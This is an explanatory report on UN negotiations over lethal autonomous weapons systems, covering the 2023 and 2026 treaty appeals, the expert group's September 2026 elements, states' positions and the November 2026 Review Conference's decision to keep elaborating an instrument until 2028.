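# UN negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons systems and the call for a treaty by 2026

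## What are the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and where did the 2026 deadline come from?

Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss international rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest. As of early December 2026, governments had not opened negotiations on such a treaty. An expert group had agreed in September on what an instrument might contain, and in November the states in the Geneva talks gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on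 AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC is a Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that also promotes the law of armed conflict. On 12 May 2021, it published a position describing how autonomous weapons work. After a person activates or launches the weapon, it strikes when information its sensors collect from the surroundings matches a general "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will land.

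Defensive guns on warships are a familiar example. The crew turns the system on when it expects an attack, the radar searches for small objects closing at high speed, and the gun fires when one of them fits the profile, without a sailor selecting it. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, told reporters at the *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci* (2026) that navies have used such weapons for a long time and that they have caused casualties among combatants. He added that a weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and chooses what to hit is not autonomous in this sense, though some systems can switch between remote control and autonomous operation.

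Governments disagree about exactly which weapons the term should cover. The ICRC (2026) refers to weapons that "select and engage" targets, while the expert group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has "identify, select, and engage". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, listed other disagreements in a 2025 briefing in New York, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*: whether the term should cover existing defensive systems, what part a human operator must play, and whether a weapon has to be lethal to count. The ship's gun is therefore a contested case. Including it in the definition would not necessarily ban it, because most proposals follow a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of the others.

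### The rules of war that the talks turn on

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs the use of every weapon. Three of its rules on attacks come up throughout the debate.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. An object's status can change within hours. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon activated while the soldiers were aboard might strike after they had left. The risk of such a mistake is much lower with a tank or a warship, which is military by nature. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets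 of that kind.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no ratio, so a commander has to weigh the value of destroying a particular target at that moment against the likely harm to nearby civilians. An attack on a rocket launcher may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a crowded market.

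Precautions are the steps planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Each rule requires a judgement about particular facts, and with an autonomous weapon, time passes between that judgement and the strike. The delay is short for a ship's gun in open water, where there are usually few civilians. But if a munition searches a town for hours, the facts the user relied on may no longer hold when it fires. This is why delegations pay attention to limits on duration and area, which keep the situation when the weapon strikes close to the one the user assessed.

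### How the convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols set rules for particular weapons. The CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists the protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

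A state that joins the convention becomes a High Contracting Party. There were 128 in 2026, including, as in den Bosch stressed, all the major military powers. Parties are bound only by the protocols they accept. In 2016, for example, the convention had 123 parties and the protocol on explosive remnants of war had 91. A protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it.

The precedent for acting early is Protocol IV. In 1995 the parties banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and at the 2016 conference they recorded that there had been no confirmed use of such a weapon. The comparison with LAWS holds only in part, because some autonomous weapons, such as ship defences, are already in service. In den Bosch told the New York meeting that the group had begun with a concern of the future which was now "a topic of today". Autonomous weapons that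 target people are closer to the laser case. Gisel said in August 2026 that there was no confirmed evidence of fully autonomous weapons being used in this way, though he said things were heading in that direction. When a journalist asked about a report from Ukraine that an AI-guided weapon had killed three civilians, neither he nor the UN official beside him could comment.

The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if no participating state objects. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol on LAWS can decline to join it, but it can also stop everyone else from adopting it, so the talks move only as fast as the most reluctant state allows. In den Bosch defended the practice in New York, saying he would rather take extra time and bring everybody along than end up with a "relatively quick fix" that had little support among the militarily significant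 states.

### The talks from 2014 to 2023

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on LAWS, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the Review Conference, which meets roughly every five years to review the convention, created the Group of Governmental Experts. Despite the name, its members are government delegations, and any party may take part. The conference planned ten days of meetings for 2017 in two sessions, chaired by Amandeep Singh Gill of India. *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a history kept by the policy-tracking site Digital Watch, lists only the November session.

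By 2018 delegations had put four options on the table, according to Digital Watch:

- a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations;
- a political declaration of principles, such as human control over the use of force;
- more discussion of human-machine interaction and of existing legal obligations;
- no further legal measures, on the ground that IHL already applies in full.

The disagreement has always been over whether IHL is enough, not whether it covers these weapons. Peter Maurer, Spoljaric's predecessor, set out the ICRC's case that new rules would both clarify how existing law constrains autonomous weapons and supplement it, particularly on the ethical question of machines killing people. Russia has argued against new rules. In September 2026 its delegate still saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and expected LAWS to help with compliance with IHL,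 according to an unofficial machine transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in November.

In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, ten from the previous year and a new one on human-machine interaction, and the parties endorsed them. The principles affirm that IHL applies to LAWS and that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. They are not binding, and they did not resolve the choice among the four options.

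After that the talks stalled. The group ended its 2021 sessions without consensus on conclusions or recommendations. The Review Conference of December 2021 only extended the group's work, with a new instruction to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in CCW, 2022). After eight years of meetings, supporters of a treaty had no draft and no agreement that there should be one.

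The mandate of November 2023 went further. The CCW's *Final report* (2025) records that the group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left the legal form open. The elements might end up in a binding protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so governments that wanted a treaty could agree to the mandate alongside governments that wanted none. The word "elements" was also cautious, because it covered possible contents and not the instrument itself. In 2025, In den Bosch said that agreeing a legally binding instrument went "beyond our present mandate".

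The group had a loose timetable, under which it was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025" and report to the Seventh Review Conference, which the parties later scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. It had ten meeting days a year for three years, which was an improvement because its earlier mandates had all been shorter.

### The joint appeal of October 2023

Six weeks before the parties agreed that mandate, Guterres and Spoljaric had called for a much larger step. They urged world leaders to launch negotiations on a legally binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026" (ICRC, *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*). UNODA (2023), the UN's disarmament office, dates their appeal to 5 October 2023.

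The 2026 deadline was for finishing negotiations. Later accounts have confused this. A 2025 account by in den Bosch gave the deadline as the end of that year, and ABC News described 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. The difference affects how one judges the outcome, because even if the parties had opened treaty negotiations in November 2026, they would have missed the deadline in the appeal by a wide margin.

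Guterres and Spoljaric wanted a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Their example was weapons controlled by machine learning algorithms, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That is a rough description. Machine learning systems derive their behaviour from training data and can be hard to predict in unfamiliar conditions, but they vary widely, so a rule about predictable effects would require assessing each weapon individually, whatever technique it uses. Guterres and Spoljaric also called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", and wrote that international law should prohibit machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement.

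For all other autonomous weapons they asked for restrictions:

- on where, when and for how long armed forces use them;
- on the types of target and the scale of force;
- to ensure effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

Their legal argument was that without a specific agreement, states "can hold different views" about how general rules apply.

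The 2026 deadline came from Guterres. On 20 July 2023, in *Launching New Agenda for Peace Policy Brief* (2023), he presented proposals on peace and security ahead of a planned UN summit. In the brief itself, the UN's *A New Agenda for Peace*, he recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" on LAWS. The joint appeal's sentence about machines with the power to take lives also comes from the brief, nearly word for word.

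His proposed ban, however, set two conditions: that no human controls or oversees the system, and that armed forces cannot use it in compliance with IHL. All other types would be regulated. If a system must meet both conditions to be banned, the ban adds little, because using a system that meets the second is already unlawful.

The more exact prohibitions go back to the ICRC, which had urged states since 2015 to agree limits. Its 2021 position recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those "designed or used to apply force against persons". The joint appeal's limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and its demand for human supervision, also follow that position closely. The 2021 position is stricter on two points. It proposes the ban on targeting people as a treaty rule, while the appeal presents it as a moral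 line, and it suggests keeping autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present.

Guterres repeated the 2026 deadline in a report of 6 August 2024, as Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, noted. By then the expert group was working under its mandate of November 2023, whose timetable did not match that deadline. Nobody had been told to write a treaty. If the group did everything its mandate required, it would deliver possible contents for an instrument, whose legal form was still unknown, at a conference in the last six weeks of 2026.

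### The renewed appeal of August 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric issued a second appeal on 25 August 2026, six days before the expert group's final session. In the text the ICRC published, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" and that the gap between technology and regulation had widened since 2023. They still wanted a legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, but three things in their request had changed.

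The 2023 call for states to conclude negotiations by 2026 had been replaced by a statement that negotiations "must begin now", with no year for finishing them. In its working paper of the same month, the ICRC asked for a mandate to negotiate in 2027, after the original deadline.

In their 2026 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric called the November Review Conference "the clearest path available" for a decision to negotiate. In 2023 they had mentioned earlier discussions in the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly without choosing among them. At the Review Conference, a single government could block the decision.

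Finally, the second appeal omits the first's list of limits and its passage on machine learning, and refers instead to the groundwork that states had laid. Gisel told reporters that the ICRC's proposed prohibitions covered unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and that other systems would face restrictions. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, said at the same briefing that it was up to states to decide the framework and timeline of any negotiations, and that the process was unlikely to happen overnight.

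## What did the expert group agree in September 2026, and what was taken out?

On the night of 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted by consensus a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument on LAWS. The elements describe what a LAWS is, rule out systems that cannot comply with IHL, call for "control and human judgement" over the others, and list measures on testing, training and accountability. To get every delegation to agree, the group dropped several widely supported provisions.

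### How the group worked

The group spent most of its thirty meeting days on a rolling text, which Robert in den Bosch proposed at the second session of 2024. It combined states' proposals into draft elements, and he revised it as delegations commented. He later said that it had moved delegations from "political positioning" to legal, military and technological questions, according to the United Nations machine transcript of the September preparatory meeting. He also held many informal consultations. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes one held online in January 2026 for observers, such as civil society groups and states outside the convention.

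The GGE on LAWS opened the December 2025 version with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph for two years and still object to it in the last week. Austria later complained that a few delegations had done this.

UNODA lists a draft report of 7 July and a revision of 3 September, the day before the session was due to end. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch planned in March to leave out recommendations. The final report nevertheless recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements and that it decide by consensus how the group's work might continue. On the last evening he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for meeting past a deadline. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

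The ICRC working paper of August 2026 describes the July draft paragraph by paragraph. The Human Rights Watch account and In den Bosch's presentation cover the main changes in the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a LAWS is | "Functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | Components "functionally integrated" (June wording) | Weapons and components "operating together" |
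| Manufacture, acquisition and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the system cannot comply with IHL | Kept | Removed |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | Same order | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law the human role must uphold | "International law, in particular IHL" | Same | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Still under discussion on 1 September | Removed |
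| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Required | Removed |
| Types of target | "Military objects" | Limit removed | No limit in the chair's summary |

### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 25 sets out what all the other elements apply to. In den Bosch called it a working characterization, and a sub-paragraph allows for later changes.

The characterization begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", as the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A radar, a computer and a launcher in three different places can therefore form one system. In November 2024 the group had provisionally agreed on an "integrated combination", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress. A later version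 from the chair used "functionally integrated technological components", as Sari quotes it in a working paper on target selection (2026).

Sari thinks that by dropping integration, the group lost a limit on what counts as part of a weapon. As he reads it, the older wording covered only the parts a weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon. "Operating together" is looser. In a networked force, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and this combination can change from strike to strike, so nobody could say in advance which combination is the weapon system.

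In den Bosch told delegates on 31 August that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. His statement is evidence of what he intended, but governments that later disagree about a particular network will argue from the adopted text, which no longer mentions integration.

The combination must also be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The November 2024 version had "identify and/or select", so a system that chose among targets people had already identified could have qualified. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch read an understanding into the record before the adoption. He said that what a system can do matters, not its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

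Sari's second objection is that "capable", read literally, may cover individual sensors and data processors because they could contribute to a strike. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires its parties to review new weapons for legality, so they might have to review equipment that is not a weapon. Sari doubts whether anyone intended this breadth, though he does not call it a flaw. The grammar narrows the reading a little, because the combination as a whole must be capable and a radar alone cannot engage anything, but it does not show where the combination ends.

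The word "capable" also applies to the next phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", so a system that can kill is still a LAWS when its user sends it against an empty vehicle. A device that can only jam radios would presumably fall outside the definition.

The last element is "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Describing targets in general terms does not count as intervention, so a system is still a LAWS if personnel give it a set of potential targets or the characteristics of such targets. It does count if personnel have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", and in den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation they had identified. A category of targets from which the system chooses what to strike is not a specific group.

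### The prohibitions

The December text prohibited the use of LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibited using LAWS when the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use", and directing them at civilians or civilian objects. The July draft kept these prohibitions, and Human Rights Watch confirms that the adopted report restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

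All three stay close to existing law. The second is the most useful because it lets a commander apply a general rule by asking, "Do I know what this autonomous weapon will do here, today?" A commander may be able to answer yes in a desert but not in a town, even with the same weapon.

Under a fourth paragraph, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, except for the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations, according to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He suggested that the matter might return in future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the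 deletion.

Human Rights Watch reports that references to design and development were also removed. In December the group had wanted states to take the prohibitions and measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of LAWS. Together, the two cuts focus the prohibitions more on the use of a weapon. The text still includes legal reviews, which are now the main check on a weapon before a soldier has it.

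### Control and human judgement

The human role took up more of the final week than any other issue. Delegates disagreed over whether to keep the phrase "human judgment and control" or put control first. Israel's delegate argued on 1 September that the phrase, read as a single concept, suggests that someone must control the system continuously while it operates, when a person may instead exercise judgement earlier, through the system's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom, Japan and Australia also backed putting control first. Pakistan's delegate replied that if only the judgement is "human", readers may conclude that a machine can control itself. China, Norway and Sri Lanka also preferred the old order, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon.

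The practical question was whether anyone must be able to act after launch. Ireland proposed that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate objected that air defences may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway denied that the Irish wording meant constant control. Its delegate said that if the law requires a fresh judgement because circumstances have changed, someone must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon.

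Singapore's example is strong for a ship's gun but weak for a munition that searches for hours, where there is often time to intervene, so it was hard to write one sentence that covered both. The ICRC proposed a middle position, that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack.

Delegations also disagreed about the list of measures for exercising control, such as limits on the duration and area of an operation. Israel wanted states to apply them "where appropriate", and Australia could not accept a list that was compulsory in all circumstances. Bangladesh and Belgium wanted the measures to be obligatory. The ICRC said that making them optional would leave them meaningless, because they set no maximum area or duration and reflect what armed forces already do.

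Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but positions in the debate of 1 September were more mixed. China objected to the limits on scale, duration and area. Denmark, which supported the chair's package, welcomed the removal of a limit on the number of engagements. The United States found the clause against changing a weapon's mission parameters "problematic", and wanted deactivation only "to the extent feasible". But its delegate also called one of the chair's verbs too weak, because people need to limit a weapon's effects as the law requires, not just be able to limit them. He said the rules on attack always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm.

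Human Rights Watch also lists among the cuts a narrowing from all international law to "only" IHL, which is not quite right. Israel asked for IHL alone, while Pakistan, Panama and Ukraine defended a broader reference that would include state responsibility or human rights law. The United States suggested "international law applicable in armed conflict", and in den Bosch used that wording when he presented the adopted report. Norway's delegate understood it to include human rights law wherever that law applies in armed conflict. The wording leaves out the law for other situations, such as peacetime policing.

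The reference to ethics was also removed, according to Human Rights Watch. In December the group had asked for "due regard for ethical considerations" when commanders assess how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Israel found the mixture of legal and ethical assessment confusing, and the United Arab Emirates wanted to ensure that nobody could derive new legal duties from the wording.

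### Measures across a weapon's life, and accountability

The December text set out what states should do before and during deployment. They were to review a weapon's legality, review it again after changes that significantly affect its targeting, test it in realistic simulations, train its users, and reduce both bias in its data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. In den Bosch said the adopted report contains a broad range of such measures, based on a requirement that people be able to understand how a LAWS is used and what effects to expect.

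The December text does not contain the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked the group to restore them, and the July draft required them for the operation and functioning of LAWS. On 2 September Mexico welcomed their return, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), another machine transcript. A day later, in den Bosch acknowledged that the paragraph on understanding a weapon's effects contained terms that some delegations did not regard as agreed under IHL. He kept the paragraph because it mattered to many others, and added a clarification. The final version omitted all four terms. Human Rights Watch calls this a cut, which is accurate when the final version is compared with the July draft but not with the December text.

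Removing "reliability" and "traceability" is a considerable practical loss, because a procurement officer could have turned them into tests and logs. A requirement that people *can* understand a weapon's effects has a similar aim but is harder to translate into such checks.

On accountability, the group had written in December that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States were to ensure that individuals answer for their use of LAWS, provide understandable controls and training, and have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. In den Bosch trimmed the closing paragraphs on 3 September to reflect states' differing obligations and to avoid "interfering in internal matters". The adopted elements still cover responsibility and accountability, but include less detail on how a state should organise them.

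### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a munition to search a 10 km by 10 km area for two hours and strike up to three vehicles that match a tank profile. The munition is a LAWS under paragraph 25 because the commander has chosen a class of target and the munition selects which vehicles to hit. It can also kill the vehicles' crews.

If an operator sees a tank on a screen and fires a missile at it, the missile falls outside the characterization even if it steers itself, because a person identified and selected the target. IHL still governs the attack. If the same missile also had a mode for finding tanks by itself, in den Bosch's reading of "capable" would include it, even when nobody used that mode. If the commander sent the munition against three particular tanks that a reconnaissance team had found, those would be a "specific group of targets", and the munition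 would not count as a LAWS for that attack. It is not obvious how this fits with a test based on capability, since the munition itself has not changed.

For the munition that searches the whole area, the clauses would work roughly as follows, taking the December wording where the final changes did not touch the point:

- **Prohibitions.** The commander must be able to anticipate and limit the effects over 100 square kilometres and two hours. If the area contains a village where farm machinery could match the profile, that may be impossible, and the attack would be unlawful.
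- **Control and judgement.** Someone in a responsible chain of command has to assess the expected effects, including harm to civilians near a tank. The target profile, the two hours and the search area are the kinds of limit the group discussed. So is the maximum of three strikes, although in den Bosch dropped that item from his proposal of 1 September. No clause says whether 100 square kilometres is too much.
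- **Changes after launch.** The munition should not extend its search area or switch from tanks to trucks unless a person authorises it, and there should be a way to deactivate it.
- **Before and after.** The state reviews the weapon's legality, tests it in realistic conditions and trains its users. If it hits a school bus, the people who planned and ordered the attack remain responsible.

### The two provisions the ICRC wanted

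In its August working paper, the ICRC accepted the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but recommended two additions. The first would prohibit developing or using LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The second would restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. The invented munition would comply with both because its target profile describes a tank. It would violate the first if the profile described a person carrying a rifle, and the second if it described a pickup truck.

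The ICRC gave three reasons for the ban on targeting people. First, it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A tank remains a military target, but a fighter who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful one, and the weapon's sensor has to detect that change. Second, once states have developed these weapons, police forces may also use them, although human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups and criminals may acquire or modify them.

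The limit on objects is meant for cases like the civilian bus that no longer carries soldiers when the weapon strikes. The ICRC presented this limit as a return to earlier drafts, including the December text. But that text has only "military objects", so adding "by nature" would have made the limit clearer and probably stricter.

Israel made the most direct case against new limits of this kind on 1 September, when its delegate said that existing IHL is enough to regulate any weapon with autonomous capabilities. The argument has force, because IHL already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who surrender, and a weapon that cannot respect those rules is unlawful without a special ban. The ICRC's provisions would also prohibit some attacks that are lawful today, such as one on an ordinary truck full of ammunition or on infantry advancing across open ground with no civilians for miles.

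Israel's argument answers the ICRC's first reason better than the other two. IHL does not govern ordinary policing, and a commander's careful use of a weapon in battle does not stop a criminal gang from obtaining it. On surrender, too, the argument assumes that armed forces will know in advance when a system cannot cope, which the ICRC doubts. The summary of the agreed elements by in den Bosch includes neither provision.

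### How delegations judged the result

In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result". He acknowledged that no delegation got the text it preferred and that each had made difficult concessions, but said this was "not a loss".

Switzerland and the United States assessed the draft on 3 September, before the final changes. The Swiss delegate found many elements less ambitious than his government wanted, and called the draft the minimum needed to move forward. His three tests were whether it was legally sound, kept the two-tier approach, and gave a robust enough basis for the next phase. The American delegate used the same tests and thought the draft did well on the last two. He was still concerned about its legal soundness, and in particular did not want the group to present something as an existing legal principle when it was not one.

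Austria gave a harsher verdict a week after the adoption. Its delegate said the ambition of the outcome was "quite below our expectations", but that the group now had a solid basis and should use it for a negotiating mandate.

Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded a long list of reservations. Its delegate said that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to duties each state already has. In Türkiye's view, references to control do not require constant direct control over a weapon, and the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

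## Why did the November 2026 conference not open treaty negotiations?

The Seventh Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without opening treaty negotiations, because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and the parties decide by consensus. This account comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Magnus Løvold (2026), who writes a newsletter on the talks for Lex International and openly favours a treaty. The United States had also come to Geneva opposed to binding rules. The parties settled for a mandate under which the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding.

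### The argument over new law

In September, Russia's delegate argued that international humanitarian law is enough and that lethal autonomous weapons systems could reduce harm, according to the unofficial machine transcript of the preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention. He called human control an important means of complying with the law, but wanted states to decide on its "specific forms and methods" themselves.

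Austria's delegate, who spoke soon afterwards, wanted legal clarity to prevent "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". This is a good answer to the Russian point about control. One state might require an operator who watches the weapon and can stop it, while another might accept an officer's approval of the target profile months earlier. If each state chooses its own form of control, both can claim to comply, and there is no agreed standard for disputing either claim.

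Russia also objected to "preventive" restrictions. The ICRC (2026) had argued in an August advocacy paper that the purpose of restrictions is prevention, as it was with blinding lasers, and that autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain after wide deployment. As armed forces rely more on these weapons, rules become more urgent, but their governments become less willing to accept them.

The United States made a more detailed case in WP.2, a working paper of 4 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes and summarises the paper. The United States also holds that existing law covers autonomous weapons. It wanted a non-binding text because states could adopt it faster and update it as technology and military practice change. It added that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it and for the rest.

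The objection about separate regimes has some force. Even the protocol on blinding lasers had only 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Three decades after the protocol was adopted, 17 of the convention's 128 parties had therefore still not joined it. But a non-binding text does not put every country under the same rules either, because any government can ignore it.

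The argument that a non-binding text saves time is weaker. The expert group needed three years to agree on non-binding elements because delegations disputed the wording as if it were legally binding. A non-binding text saves time mainly at the end, because states need not ratify it. Revising a treaty takes longer than revising a non-binding text, but the parties did amend the protocol on mines in 1996.

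Washington's last argument was humanitarian. The United States denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. "Appropriate use of autonomous functions", it wrote, can reduce the risks to civilians, so hampering such innovation would defeat the purposes of the convention. This argument depends heavily on which uses count as appropriate. A system that hits a radar more precisely than an unguided shell may spare lives, and a two-tier treaty would allow it under restrictions. Shortly before the conference, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for bans on the same two narrower groups as the ICRC: autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable. The American argument does not show that those weapons reduce harm.

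### Where other governments stood

France and Germany were ready to negotiate. In November 2025 they were among 44 states that sponsored a joint working paper (United Nations, 2025) describing the rolling text as a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. The paper referred to "an instrument", so it did not commit its sponsors to a binding one.

The United Kingdom, China, Japan and South Africa did not sponsor it. At the September meeting, the British delegate asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus on the elements. China's delegate supported developing rules on emerging technologies within the convention and hoped for "a mutually acceptable mandate". Neither delegate said whether the result should be binding.

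Japan was closer to the American position. In a May 2024 submission to the United Nations, it said it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions. It also considered it essential that states with advanced technology take part. South Africa belongs to the African Group, which supported a legally binding instrument in March 2026 and in September called the draft elements "a sufficient foundation for negotiations".

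### Four versions of the mandate

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama acted first by proposing three negotiating sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, as Løvold (2026) reported in mid-October in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. They named no specific prohibitions, but negotiators were to build on the September elements. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots welcomed the plan. The seven states submitted the plan to the conference as working paper WP.7, dated 13 November.

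A second proposal for a protocol gave the negotiators until 2028. Løvold says a clear majority backed it early in the week, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (WP.2) | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029; report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 a year |
| Seven states led by Austria (WP.7) | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
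| Protocol by 2028 | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The adopted decision combines the deadline of the 2028 proposal with the number of meeting days in the American plan. This gives the expert group 20 days in all, fewer than under any of the other plans and fewer than the 30 it spent on the elements alone. The seven states would have given negotiators 25 days, the 2028 proposal 30, and the American plan 30 before a first version was due.

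The proposals also differed on how to handle unresolved questions. The United States wanted the expert group to keep working on them for five more years. The seven states wanted to settle them during negotiations, and Austria had warned in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". The expert group's record partly supports Austria's view, since delegations made their largest concessions in the last week, when they had to adopt something.

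### How many states wanted a treaty

Supporters of negotiations cited several totals that measure different things. The figure of 76 states comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots. It had counted 46 states by the end of 2025, then added 26 after the expert group's March session and four in September, when Brazil delivered a joint statement for 47 countries. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) repeats the total and credits the campaign, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

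A state counted as a supporter if it said, alone or as part of a group, that the expert group's text was a basis for negotiating an instrument. Some of the 76 supporters had never explicitly asked for a legally binding instrument. The 76 states had also endorsed drafts from May 2025 to 31 August 2026, before the last round of cuts. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, more than half of its 128 parties.

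The higher figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, an announcement published midway through the November conference. The announcement counts states that support binding law, not a particular text, so the increase from 76 to 98 does not mean that 22 governments changed their minds in ten weeks. A state that supports the goal also may not accept a given deadline or list of prohibitions. Automated Decision Research's broadest count is 130, which includes every state that has expressed general support for a binding instrument at any time since its monitoring began.

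Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told Edwards that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia. But these opponents take a large part in the talks. Automated Decision Research found that Russia spoke more than any other country in the March session, and that of the 26 countries that spoke most often, 13 supported a legal instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

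Only the counts of 98 and 130 measure states' support for binding law, and both indicate a majority. That would have mattered a great deal if the Review Conference had decided by majority vote. Because it did not, the majority put pressure on the opponents but could not overrule them.

### The week of 16 to 20 November

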